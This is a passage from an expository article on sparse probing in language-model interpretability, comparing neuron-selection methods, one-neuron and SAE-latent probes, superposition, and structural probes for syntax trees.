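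Gurnee and colleagues propose a more gradual version called adaptive thresholding. It fits an elastic-net probe, keeps the neurons with the largest weights, refits on those, and repeats, keeping fewer each time. Refitting lets the remaining neurons take over the weight of the discarded ones. How much this helps depends on how many neurons each step removes. In the same example, cutting straight from 100 neurons to 50 would discard every copy. Removing one neuron at a time would raise the weight of each surviving copy until only two or three were left, and these would be kept over the weaker neurons. A probe on the final ten neurons would then be about 98% accurate. Adaptive thresholding also produces a probe at each size it steps through, so Gurnee and colleagues recommend it for sweeping over a wide range of k. Like greedy search, it can't correct an early mistake, because discarded neurons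 never return.

### One fit for every set of neurons

Greedy search is slow because it refits the probe for each candidate set. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues avoid refitting by modelling the activations themselves. For each label v, they fit a Gaussian distribution with mean μ_v and covariance matrix Σ_v, then obtain the label's probability from Bayes' rule:

p(v | h) = p(v) N(h; μ_v, Σ_v) / Σ_{v′} p(v′) N(h; μ_{v′}, Σ_{v′})

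Any subset of jointly Gaussian variables is also jointly Gaussian, and deleting the other neurons' entries from μ_v and their rows and columns from Σ_v gives its mean and covariance. One fit therefore supplies a probe for all 2^768 sets of neurons, and greedy search only has to evaluate a formula at each step.

The model is convenient but needs many parameters, with 768 averages and 295,296 variances and covariances for each label. When there are fewer examples than neurons, the plain estimate of Σ_v is degenerate, so Torroba Hennigen and colleagues add a Bayesian prior to stabilise it. The model also assumes that activations are Gaussian, which is false for some neurons.

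The Gaussian probe is also not linear, because each label has its own covariance matrix, so the boundary between two labels can be an ellipse, a parabola or a hyperbola. On the neuron with standard deviations of 1 and 3, the Gaussian probe is 74% accurate when the classes are equally common, while logistic regression does no better than chance. A set of neurons that works well for the Gaussian probe may therefore work poorly for a linear one.

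Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, keep the linear probe and train it to cope with missing neurons. In each training step, they draw five random sets of neurons and set all other activations to zero. They then adjust the weights to make the correct label more probable given what is left. Formally, they treat the set C as a hidden variable with a uniform prior:

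p(y | h) = Σ_C p_θ(y | h_C) p(C)

This sum has 2^768 terms, so they maximise a lower bound on its logarithm instead:

E_{C∼q}[log p_θ(y, C | h)] + H(q)

Training also adjusts the distribution q, which determines how often each set of neurons comes up, and the entropy term H(q) favors variety among the sets. After training, greedy search can score any set with the same weights θ.

They try two forms of q. Under Poisson sampling, each neuron enters the set independently with its own learned probability. If all those probabilities were one half, nearly every set would contain between 340 and 430 neurons, and the probe would in practice never be trained on sets of ten. Conditional Poisson sampling first draws a size uniformly and then draws a set of that size, so the probe is regularly trained on small sets. In both versions, each neuron has a single weight for all sets, although its ideal weight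 depends on which other neurons are in the set.

### Searching with a proof

The methods so far give no indication of how far their choice is from the best one. Optimal sparse probing, also proposed by Gurnee and colleagues, can prove that no better set exists. It uses a support vector machine, a linear classifier with a slightly different loss from logistic regression, and minimises

Σ_i max(0, 1 − y_i(w·h_i + b)) + (1/2γ) Σ_j w_j²

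over all weight vectors with at most k non-zero entries.

The solver uses a technique called cutting planes. Let s be a list of zeros and ones that marks which neurons the probe may use, and let c(s) be the lowest loss it can reach with them. This function is convex in s (once its entries may also take values between zero and one), so fitting a probe for one set s_t gives a lower bound on the loss of every other set:

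c(s) ≥ c(s_t) + ∇c(s_t)·(s − s_t)

The solver picks the set of neurons with the lowest loss allowed by the bounds so far, fits a probe to it, and adds the resulting bound. As bounds accumulate, they rule out more sets without the solver having to fit probes to them. Once the lowest remaining bound reaches the loss of the best set found, that set is provably optimal.

In the worst case this can still take a very long time. A heavier penalty on squared weights speeds it up but also changes which set counts as best. Gurnee and colleagues report that they often had to set the penalty fairly high. They also gave the solver only the 50 neurons with the largest mean difference and stopped it after 60 seconds, a limit it often reached. There are about 540 million ways to choose 8 neurons from 50, compared with about 3 × 10¹⁹ from the 1,024 neurons that the other methods could use. A proof of optimality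 therefore covers only sets drawn from those 50 neurons, which would never include a neuron like B.

### How the selections compare

In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues compared most of these methods on feed-forward neurons in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The table gives the average F1 on test data for over 100 yes-or-no features, using the best layer for each feature and model.

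| Selection method | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 8 | Runtime (s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.663 | 0.712 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.867 | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.856 | 0.867 | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.851 | 0.863 | 0.876 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| L1 weights | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.871 | 0.890 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
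| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.876 | 0.891 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

Using a selection method matters far more than which method is used. At k = 1, every method beats choosing a neuron at random by about 25 points, and the methods differ from each other by at most 1.4. (Gurnee and colleagues say that in all experiments they first narrowed each layer to the 1,024 neurons with the largest mean difference, so even the "random" neurons were probably better than average.) The mean difference works better than L1 weights at k = 1 and 2, but L1 is better from k = 3 onward, by 1.6 points at k = 8. One would expect this if the neurons with the largest mean differences carry some of the same information.

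Optimal sparse probing does best at k = 2 to 5, but L1 overtakes it from k = 6. The solver's restriction to 50 candidates, the time limit and the heavy penalty may each help explain this. Even an exact solution only minimizes the training loss, so it may not have the highest F1 on new examples. Gurnee and colleagues suggest using a fast method to find promising neurons and layers, and an exact one to improve and check the result. They left adaptive thresholding out of this comparison, so how it ranks against the other methods is unknown.

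In December 2025, a replication by Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), *From Isolation to Entanglement*, compared the two most practical methods, L1 weights and the mean difference, on Pythia 70M and found the opposite order. L1 was better at low k, and the mean difference generally overtook it between k = 5 and k = 10. Their setting differed from the earlier one. They used sentences from an artificial grammar, labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain, and deliberately varied how strongly some of these concepts were correlated in the training data. Their sparse probes mainly read features learned by sparse autoencoders, and they scored probes by the average correlation between the probe's output and the label.

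Any of those differences could be responsible, and neither paper tests them separately. The strength of the L1 penalty could also matter. If the penalty leaves only a handful of weights nonzero, there is no basis for ranking the remaining neurons, so later choices would be close to arbitrary. There is no good reason yet to expect either method to do better on a new model, and a researcher who needs the smallest possible set should try both. Neither comparison used a model with more than 6.9 billion parameters.

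### When the classifier is to blame

A selection method's accuracy curve depends on the classifier as well as the neurons chosen. Stańczak and colleagues show how much the classifier matters. They tested several probes on residual-stream neurons in multilingual BERT, using 100 random sets of each size. Because the sets were random, differences between the probes can't be due to neuron selection.

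The score is normalised mutual information, the fraction of the uncertainty about the label that the probe's predictions remove. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always outputs the overall frequency of each label scores 0. A probe that is confidently wrong can score far below zero. The upper part of the table averages over 29 combinations of language and grammatical attribute, and the lower part averages over six of them.

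| Probe | 10 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 | 768 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conditional Poisson | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Poisson | −0.18 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Dense linear, other neurons zeroed | −0.28 | −0.18 | −0.06 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Gaussian | −0.15 | −1.20 | −3.97 | −61.70 | −413.80 | −1,067.08 |
| *Six combinations only:* | | | | | | |
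| Conditional Poisson | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Poisson | −0.10 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Linear, refitted for every set | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

The dense linear probe is the best of the four in the upper part when it has all 768 neurons, but the worst of the linear ones when it has fewer, because its weights were fitted with every neuron present. Refitting recovers a good deal of information from just fifty neurons, but a researcher who plotted the dense probe's scores might conclude that the concepts need hundreds. Conditional Poisson sampling closes much of the gap with refitting, but on sets of ten neurons it still scores less than half as much as a refitted probe. Refitting took hours for a single attribute, compared with minutes or seconds for the other probes.

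The Gaussian probe's scores collapse as neurons are added because the probe is overconfident. A prediction that gives the correct label a probability of 2^−1000 adds 1,000 bits to the loss but counts as only one error, and the probe's accuracy tended to be higher than that of Stańczak and colleagues' own probes. The neurons can't be the cause, since an ideal classifier could ignore the extra activations, so adding them never removes information.

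When each probe instead chose its own neurons by greedy search, the Gaussian and conditional Poisson probes did about equally well with few neurons, but the Gaussian probe again fell far behind with many. This comparison mixes the quality of the selection with that of the classifier. Antverg and Belinkov had separated the two a year earlier by pairing every ranking with two different classifiers.

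One study covered 13 grammatical attributes in nine languages, using residual-stream neurons from layers 2, 7 and 12 of multilingual BERT, for a total of 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer. It ranked the neurons by linear-probe weights, by greedy search with the Gaussian probe, and by mean difference, then added the reverse of each ranking and a random order, for seven rankings in all. For each ranking, it trained a linear classifier and a Gaussian one on the top k neurons, with k up to 150.

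If the curves reflected only the rankings, a sensible ranking would beat a reversed one no matter which classifier each was used with. This held in almost half of the combinations. In many of the others, the Gaussian classifier did better with random or even reversed rankings than the linear classifier did with its own ranking. In the rest, the Gaussian classifier did so badly that the linear classifier beat it even when using random or reversed rankings. The Gaussian classifier's accuracy sometimes fell as neurons were added, occasionally below that of always guessing the most common label. Results for XLM-R, another multilingual model, were very similar.

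Antverg and Belinkov explain the Gaussian classifier's successes partly by memorisation. It did relatively well when they gave each word an arbitrary label, which suggests that it can learn the labels of particular words without finding the grammatical attribute. Memorisation is especially useful for parts of speech, because pronouns, determiners and other function words recur often. The classifier also has many more parameters for memorising than a linear one. On 150 neurons it fits 11,475 averages, variances and covariances per label, compared with 151 numbers for a linear classifier. They say it fails when few or none of the neurons that are informative about an attribute have Gaussian activations.

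The rankings were still informative. With either classifier, the intended order was significantly better than a random one, and a random order was significantly better than a reversed one. The three methods' lists of 100 neurons, out of 768, also always had more neurons in common than the roughly 1.7 expected by chance. The lists based on weights and on mean differences usually overlapped most.

A fair comparison of rankings uses the same classifier for all of them. On small sets, the linear classifier did better with the neurons chosen by the Gaussian probe than with those ranked highest by its own weights, but on larger sets its own ranking was better. Ranking by mean difference usually did somewhat worse than both. Greedy search examines every option for the first neuron but a shrinking fraction of the possible sets after that, and the Gaussian probe undervalues neurons that don't fit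 its assumption.

Before concluding from a poor accuracy curve that a few neurons don't encode a concept, a researcher should refit the probe at each size and try a second classifier on the same neurons. If accuracy falls as neurons are added, that suggests the classifier is fitting poorly. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues report the highest accuracy reached by any subset so far, which gives a fairer estimate of the information in the neurons but hides these drops.

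Gurnee and colleagues present optimal sparse probing as an answer to Antverg and Belinkov's objection, and in principle it answers part of it. If the solver finishes, no other set of k candidate neurons would let this linear probe fit the training data better, so a high minimum loss can't be due to a bad ranking. That is close to what the minimal size of a linear probe is supposed to measure. But another kind of classifier might still read the concept from fewer neurons, and a successful probe might have memorised words. Other neurons might also work just as well as the chosen ones. If fifty neurons were copies of one another, a proof that one was optimal would apply equally to the other forty-nine.

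## How accuracy changes with the number of neurons or learned features

The best-known one-neuron probe comes from the 2017 paper *Learning to generate reviews and discovering sentiment*, by Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever. They trained a recurrent network (a predecessor of the transformer) to predict the next character of Amazon product reviews. One of its 4,096 units tracked whether the review was positive or negative, although the network was trained without sentiment labels. A threshold on this "sentiment neuron" classified film reviews almost as accurately as a probe on all the units together. So a network can have a neuron dedicated to an abstract concept, but this was one concept in one network, trained entirely on opinions.

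In 2020, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues studied grammatical attributes such as tense, number and case in 36 languages. They compared BERT with fastText, an older model that gives a word the same vector in every sentence. On average, 35 of BERT's 768 residual-stream neurons were enough to recover a reasonable share of the information about an attribute, and further neurons added little. Two neurons largely separated the English past tense from the present. FastText almost always needed fewer dimensions than BERT.

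The figure of 35 is not quite a minimal size, because a "reasonable" share is not a fixed tolerance and the probe was the Gaussian classifier, whose boundaries can curve. It also doesn't show that the code was local, because a small part of a fully distributed code can be enough when the signal is strong. Suppose a concept is spread evenly over 768 neurons with independent noise, and the class averages are 12 standard deviations apart along the best direction. By the formula for independent noise, any 35 of those neurons would give an accuracy of Φ(12 × √(35/768) / 2), or about 90%.

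### A hundred concepts in seven models

The 2023 study by Gurnee and colleagues covered far more kinds of concept. Its features came from ten collections: the language of a text, the programming language of a file, the source of a document, parts of speech, grammatical dependencies, word forms, plain-text properties such as capital letters, LaTeX markup, compound words, and facts about people. The seven Pythia models ranged from 12,288 feed-forward neurons in total to 524,288. For every feature and layer, the experimenters used adaptive thresholding to shrink the probe from 256 neurons to one. They then took the layer with the best F1 on test data and averaged over the features in a collection. (Taking the best of 32 layers flatters a large model slightly more than taking the best of six flatters a small one.)

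Individual features differed far more than the averages given earlier suggest. For some languages, a single neuron was nearly perfect. Gurnee and colleagues had also hoped to find a "falsehood" neuron using a set of true and false factual statements, but sparse probes did badly on it. Accuracy kept improving until about 1,024 neurons, where it reached 90% in the best layer. They suspect that the probe was detecting signs of confusion at an unexpected ending, which would also separate true statements from false ones.

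Probes for prefixes and suffixes also needed many neurons. This may be because a token's own vector already contains its spelling, so the feed-forward layers have little need to compute it again. A dense probe could still read the spelling from those layers. A concept that sparse probes detect poorly in one part of a network may therefore still have a simple code in another.

### Compound words

Gurnee and colleagues chose 21 pairs of words that mean something different together than they do separately, such as "prime factors" and "social security". For each pair, they collected 2,000 short passages that ended with it, 4,000 in which a different word followed the first, and 4,000 in which a different word preceded the second. Many single neurons separated the passages ending with the pair from the others almost perfectly.

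In ordinary text, however, the same neurons responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in Pythia 70M fired on "prime factors" but also on "International Coven", the beginning of "International Covenant". In a search of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on German words beginning with "Schönhe". A probe therefore needed only one neuron when the negative examples were near misses, but isolating "social security" from a much wider range of text took the three neurons described earlier.

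The number of neurons that carry a compound word may be larger still. In the early layers of Pythia 1B, between one and five neurons usually had a clearly higher F1 than the rest, but even the fiftieth-best did well. Gurnee and colleagues also measured the probes' logistic loss, which depends on the margin between the classes as well as on correct answers. The loss fell smoothly as they added neurons, roughly as a power law, and then abruptly stopped falling. They suggest that this point could mark the number of neurons the network uses. A wide margin helps later layers by protecting them from interference, but accuracy doesn't measure margins, so it levels off sooner.

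One experiment compared probes on single neurons with one-coordinate probes on random mixtures of neurons. The 50 best neurons were more predictive than the 50 best mixtures, so the neurons are a meaningful basis for these features.

Compound words are good candidates for superposition because only one of them can end at a given token. Gurnee and colleagues show how n mutually exclusive features can fit into two dimensions. Each feature i gets a vector w_i of length α, and the vectors sit at equal angles around a circle. If feature i is active, the readout for feature j is

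ReLU(w_j·w_i + b) = ReLU(α² cos(2π(i − j)/n) + b)

Setting b = −α² cos(2π/n) cancels the two nearest neighbours, and ReLU sets everything further away to zero. The correct feature then has an output of 1 if α²(1 − cos(2π/n)) = 1. With five features, α is 1.2 and b is −0.45. With a hundred, α is about 22.5 and b about −506. Packing in more features therefore requires longer weight vectors and more negative constants. In all seven models, the combination of large input weights and negative constants was strongest in roughly the first quarter of the feed-forward layers. This supports the superposition account without relying on a probe, though other causes could produce the same pattern. The construction also describes storage in the residual stream more directly than computation by neurons.

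### Context neurons

Other features describe a whole passage, such as whether it is in French. That affects nearly every prediction about the text, so interference would do a lot of harm. Gurnee and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation over a passage and probed for nine European languages, nine programming languages and nine sources of documents. They found single neurons for many of these. Averaging could have hidden a neuron that fires only on French nouns, so they then recorded activations on every token and found that the neurons were active across the relevant passages. One neuron in Pythia 1B, for example, fired on the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. Setting the neurons for a given context to zero worsened the model's predictions mainly in that context.

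Even these neurons don't match the human category exactly. The French neuron also responds to French names in English text, and many of the code neurons don't activate inside comments. Gurnee and colleagues stress that they can't prove a neuron has only one meaning, because a random sample of text would probably miss a second trigger if it were rare enough.

### Larger models

On average, larger models had sparser codes, but the trend depended on the kind of feature. Programming languages and facts about people became easier to read from a few neurons as models grew. The sparsity of codes for parts of speech and compound words hardly changed. For some of the simplest features of plain text, the smallest models had the sparsest codes.

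Gurnee and colleagues suggest two ways that model size could affect the accuracy of a one-neuron probe, one raising it and the other lowering it. A larger model can learn rarer features, so a fact that had no neuron of its own in a small model may get one in a larger one. But a larger model can also split a broad feature into narrower ones. A small model may have one neuron for words in capitals, whereas a large one might have separate neurons for abbreviations, Python constants and words capitalized for emphasis online. A one-neuron probe for capitals would then be less accurate, even though the model had learned more.

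The comparison is also difficult because the models' layers differ in width. Each layer of Pythia 70M has 2,048 feed-forward neurons, and each layer of Pythia 6.9B has 16,384. Eight neurons are 0.4% of a layer in the small model and 0.05% in the large one, and the search in the large model has eight times as many neurons to choose from. These experiments don't settle whether "equally sparse" codes should use the same number of neurons or the same fraction.

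### Three explanations for the same curve

Superposition can explain why one neuron does badly and several do well, but Gurnee and colleagues point out that two other arrangements would give the same result. The concept may be a union of others, such as "athlete" in a network that has a neuron for each sport. It may also be a composition, as in the earlier example of the living female soccer player.

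Simple cases show how similar the curves can look. Suppose the athletes in a dataset come equally from five sports, and each sport has a neuron that detects it perfectly. One neuron then has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2 for detecting athletes, which gives an F1 of 0.33. Three neurons reach 0.75 and five reach 1. For the composed concept of a living female soccer player, suppose the three properties are independent and each applies to half the people. A neuron for one property has a recall of 1 but a precision of only 0.25, which gives an F1 of 0.40. Two neurons reach 0.67 and three reach 1. In superposition, a neuron that responds to "social security" and to nine equally common but unrelated phrases has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.1, which gives an F1 of 0.18. Adding neurons with different unrelated triggers raises the score quickly.

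The neurons themselves behave differently in the three cases:

| Explanation | Active on a positive example | One neuron alone | What else activates that neuron |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Union | Usually one neuron | High precision, low recall | Little outside the concept |
| Composition | All the neurons | High recall, low precision | Examples that share one property |
| Superposition | All the neurons | High recall, low precision | Unrelated examples |

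Checking which neurons are active together distinguishes a union from both superposition and a composition. If only the basketball neuron fires for a basketball player and only the baseball neuron fires for a baseball player, "athlete" is a union. The check doesn't distinguish a composition from superposition, because all the neurons fire together in both.

To distinguish composition from superposition, a researcher has to find out what each neuron responds to when the full concept is absent. In a composition, the researcher should be able to name each neuron's property and fit an accurate one-neuron probe for it. In superposition, the other things that activate a neuron should be unrelated. Checking this requires a broad sample of text, since the narrow compound-word dataset made superposed neurons look dedicated. It also requires judgement about what counts as unrelated. Gurnee and colleagues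 found neurons that seemed to pick out particular kinds of athlete, but averages over the whole vocabulary showed that most responded to anything about the sport, while the supposed hockey neuron appeared to respond to Canada.

Human categories may also match a network's features poorly even when none of these explanations fully applies. In Pythia 6.9B, a neuron with high recall for passive verbs also fired on neighbouring prepositions and some participles. Another neuron fired on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passives. None of the checks covers a concept that the network builds over several layers.

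Many weak, noisy detectors of a single concept would also produce a rising curve. Each detector would be unreliable, but its errors would look random rather than like responses to something else.

### Probes on learned features

A sparse autoencoder is supposed to undo superposition by giving each feature its own latent. If it succeeds, a concept spread over many neurons should need only one latent. Leo Gao and colleagues used this idea to evaluate autoencoders in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), fitting one-latent probes to labelled tasks and keeping the best latent for each task. SAEBench, a benchmark suite that Adam Karvonen and colleagues released in December 2024, also includes sparse probing among its tests.

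These tests help rank dictionaries, but a researcher who wants to detect a concept needs to know whether latents do better than an ordinary probe. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared the two on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether an athlete plays basketball, or whether one sentence follows from another. Their main experiments used the last token's residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, an open language model that Google released in 2024. They ranked latents by mean difference, kept the top k and fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty.

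On almost every task, AUROC rose with k from 1 to 512 latents. Most curves were smooth, but a few jumped at a particular k. Dictionaries that activate more latents per input gave better probes. The total number of latents in the dictionary, from about 16,000 to one million, made hardly any difference.

The table compares some of the best single latents, out of 131,000, with a dense logistic regression. Kantamneni and colleagues chose these latents because they were interesting, so the table shows the range of results rather than a typical result.

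| Task | One latent (AUROC) | Dense probe (AUROC) | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contains the phrase "living room" | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.001 |
| Fake news | 0.968 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Question about a cause | 0.947 | 0.984 | 0.037 |
| Basketball player | 0.943 | 0.995 | 0.052 |
| Spam message | 0.907 | 0.999 | 0.092 |
| Written by AI or a human | 0.816 | 0.975 | 0.159 |
| Headline from Trump's presidency | 0.812 | 0.987 | 0.175 |
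| Question about someone's beliefs | 0.638 | 0.985 | 0.347 |

A high score for one latent doesn't always mean that the dictionary contains the concept. The latent for questions about causes responded to questions beginning with "Why". The one for AI-written text fired mainly on punctuation, because AI texts in the dataset more often ended in a full stop and human texts more often ended in a space. Another latent had an AUROC of 0.99 on each of three news categories and 1.000 on a task about whether a text was short. Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that it was responding to text length. Dense probes can exploit the same flaws in the data, and a dense probe for AI-written text was also most active on punctuation.

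### Difficult training conditions

A dense probe already works well when data is plentiful. Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAE latents to be more useful when data was scarce or bad, because a probe restricted to a few meaningful features should overfit less. To test this fairly, they started with five ordinary methods: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. For each task, they picked the method with the best validation score and recorded its test score. They then repeated the process with SAE probes of 16 and 128 latents added to the choices.

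With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly when the researcher could choose SAE probes. Having that choice also brought no average gain with as few as two training examples, or when positives made up anywhere from 5% to 95% of the data, although the researcher chose SAE probes on up to 40 tasks in some conditions. Results on Llama 3.1 8B were similar.

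The experimenters tested label noise by flipping up to half of the training labels. They compared logistic regression directly with a probe on 128 latents, because validation scores are unreliable when the labels are wrong. Again, the latents had no advantage on average.

SAE probes often generalized worse than dense ones across eight tasks in which the data was changed, for example by translating the text or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. The clearest case is the "living room" latent, whose AUROC fell from almost 1 on English text to 0.64 on French because it doesn't fire on the French phrase at all. It was closer to a feature for two English words than for a kind of room. Removing apparently irrelevant latents from eight-latent probes improved AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two tasks and didn't help on a third, so irrelevant latents explain only a small part of the drop.

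In one experiment, a single latent outperformed a dense probe, but only on sentences whose labels were disputed. The experiment used a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with about a quarter of the labels, and on those sentences a latent that fires on ungrammatical text agreed with the vote more often than the dense probe did. With only two labels, agreeing with the vote there means contradicting the original label, which a probe trained on the original labels will tend not to do. Over all the sentences, the latent and the dense probe were about equally accurate, so the latent must have done worse on the undisputed ones.

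Earlier work was more positive about SAE probes. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary probes on a synthetic bioweapons dataset when the probes combined activations from every token. Kantamneni and colleagues partly reproduced this result. On 60 tasks, SAE probes that used each latent's maximum over the text beat last-token baselines 19.6% of the time, compared with 2.2% for SAE probes limited to the last token. The figure dropped to 8.7% when the ordinary probe could also weight and combine all the tokens, so most of the apparent benefit had come from reading more of the text.

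This is good evidence that the dictionaries available in early 2025 did not make better detectors, but weaker evidence against the idea that networks have sparse features. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even the true features might improve a probe only slightly. Latents are also computed from the activations, so they can't add information about an input and may lose some.

### Correlated concepts and newer dictionaries

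Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, using a smaller Gemma model and probes on 1, 16 and 128 latents. Newer designs did slightly better with ample data, but the improvement was much smaller than the variation between tasks and was not statistically significant.

Mueller and colleagues took the artificial sentences described earlier, each labelled for four concepts, and made some pairs of concepts, such as positive sentiment and science, increasingly correlated in the training data. Ordinary probes identified the concepts better than SAEs did until the correlation reached about 0.9. The probes' scores were steady up to a correlation of 0.5 and then fell, presumably because a probe for one concept can increasingly rely on the other. The scores of an SAE trained on the differences between pairs of sentences stayed about the same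 even at complete correlation.

In the same experiments, most latents responded to only one of the four concepts, and simple classifiers could recover every concept from the full set of latents. But each concept was usually spread over many latents, and sparse probes generally needed about ten before their scores levelled off. Researchers call this feature splitting, and it resembles the union described above. For instance, a dictionary might have separate latents for the past tense in different kinds of sentence. People can interpret these latents, but no single one matches the concept as a person would define it.

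How a concept is split can also depend on the training run. According to *Beyond SAEs*, published in October 2026, SAEs trained on the same data with the same settings can learn substantially different dictionaries if they start from different random numbers. The encoder is part of the problem because it estimates all the latents' strengths in a single step. The paper shows this with artificial 768-dimensional activations built from known features, about 60 of which are active at a time. After training, the experimenters kept each learned dictionary fixed and searched for better strengths for each input.

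| SAE type and number of features | Match with the true directions | Correlation with true strengths: encoder | Correlation with true strengths: after search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU, 3,072 | 0.983 | 0.833 | 0.975 |
| ReLU, 6,144 | 0.970 | 0.780 | 0.962 |
| ReLU, 12,288 | 0.367 | 0.157 | 0.168 |
| TopK, 3,072 | 0.982 | 0.862 | 0.947 |
| TopK, 12,288 | 0.181 | 0.023 | 0.023 |

TopK SAEs allow a fixed number of latents to be active at once. With 3,072 features, the dictionaries contained almost exactly the right directions, but the encoder's estimates of how strongly each feature was present were wrong, so a one-latent probe could do badly even though the dictionary had a good direction for the concept. With 12,288 features, the directions were wrong, and no amount of searching could fix them.

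The method that *Beyond SAEs* proposes drops the encoder. For each activation vector h, it finds non-negative strengths a that minimise

½‖h − Wa − b‖² + λ Σ_j a_j

where the columns of W are the dictionary's directions and b is a constant vector. It then re-estimates the strengths of the active features without the λ penalty, which would otherwise make them too small, and updates the dictionary. On artificial data, this recovered the true features almost perfectly in all 16 settings. On four real vision and language models, agreement between training runs was 17.6% higher for the directions and 35.9% higher for the strengths than the average of six kinds of SAE. More consistent dictionaries should make any count of latents easier to reproduce. They needn't make the count smaller, because a dictionary can split a concept the same way every time.

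### What a single latent contains

A one-latent probe appears to have two adjustable numbers, a weight v and a constant b, plus the choice of latent. But the latent is itself the result of a calculation. In the dictionaries that Kantamneni and colleagues used for Gemma, the activation of latent j is

z_j = e_j·h + c_j if this exceeds a threshold θ_j, and 0 otherwise

The probe then predicts σ(v z_j + b). It uses only one dictionary feature but usually depends on most of the network's activations, because the vector e_j has one weight for each of the 3,584 activations in Gemma 2 9B's residual stream. Computing z_j takes 3,586 numbers, slightly more than the 3,585 in a dense probe, and the probe adds two more, v and b.

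The threshold also affects accuracy because it sets weak activations to zero, which can filter out interference but creates ties. If a latent fires on 80% of the positive examples and on no negatives, the remaining positives are tied with every negative, and the AUROC is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. The sum e_j·h, taken before the threshold, might have ranked some of the tied examples correctly.

With several latents, the thresholds let a probe compute functions that no linear probe on the activations can. In the earlier example of two features stored as h = f₁ − f₂, a single threshold on h can't detect whether exactly one feature is active. A probe on the two latents ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h) can detect this, because they add up to the absolute value of h. So a probe can score well on a few latents even when the concept isn't linearly readable from the original activations.

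One can reasonably reply that the SAE learned its dictionary without labels, so nobody chose the directions to suit the concept, and that all concepts share the same dictionary. The strength of this reply depends on what one counts, and it is weak for storage. At 32 bits per number, the encoder for 131,072 latents takes about 15 billion bits. A dense probe takes about 115,000 bits, while naming a latent and storing two numbers takes 81. The dictionary would therefore save storage overall only after about 131,000 concepts, or roughly one per latent.

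The reply is much stronger for overfitting, because only the choice of latent and the two final numbers depend on the labels. A list of directions is also unlikely to contain a good one by accident. If noise were equal in every direction and a dense probe were 99.9% accurate, the best of 131,072 random directions in 3,584 dimensions would have an AUROC of only about 0.63. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the true figure for random directions could be higher. But many of the single latents above score over 0.9, so those dictionaries must have captured some structure in the activations.

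Whether the network learned that structure is less certain. Kantamneni and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues in which SAEs trained on networks with random weights also produced interpretable latents. In such cases, the structure probably comes from the text.

Like an SAE latent, a feed-forward neuron has thousands of input weights and a nonlinearity, so the size of a one-neuron probe leaves out just as much calculation. But the network does the neuron's calculation itself whenever it runs, and its later layers receive the result. An SAE latent is computed only in the SAE, so an accurate probe on one latent doesn't show whether the network ever separates the concept that way.

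## Limiting directions or weight precision instead of neurons

A probe on a few SAE latents first turns thousands of activations into a few numbers, then classifies those. A rank-limited probe does the same, except that it learns its directions from the labels:

z = Bh, followed by a classifier on z

For a layer of m activations, B is a k × m matrix. Each of its k rows is a direction.

### Syntax trees

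The best-known probe of this kind, from *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, reads the structure of a whole sentence. In the paper's example, "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", the word "store" is next to "was", but it is the chef who was out of food. Linguists represent this with a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. In this sentence's tree, "chef" is one link away from "was", and "store" is four links away.

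Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for a B that makes squared distances between words match the number of links:

‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² ≈ number of links between words i and j

They trained B on sentences with known trees. For each new sentence, they predicted the distance between every pair of words and kept the set of links that connected all the words with the smallest total distance. On BERT-large, this placed 82.5% of the links correctly. Linking each word to the next placed 48.9% correctly, and probing an untrained recurrent network on top of context-free word vectors placed 59.8%.

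Raising k above 64 or 128 brought no improvement, although the models had 768 or 1,024 activations per word. The probe identifies a subspace rather than individual directions, because rotating z changes B but not the distances. The distances depend only on BᵀB, whose rank, as *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) points out, is at most the number of rows in B.

Hewitt and Manning found it curious that all three models needed about the same rank. The geometry of trees may partly explain this, and why the rank was several dozen. If the squared distances match a tree exactly, each link is a vector of length one. The far ends of two links that share a word are at a squared distance of 2, so by Pythagoras's theorem the links must be perpendicular. Extending the argument to longer paths makes every link perpendicular to every other, so a sentence of n words needs n − 1 dimensions in any network,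 or 49 for a 50-word sentence. An approximate tree may need fewer.

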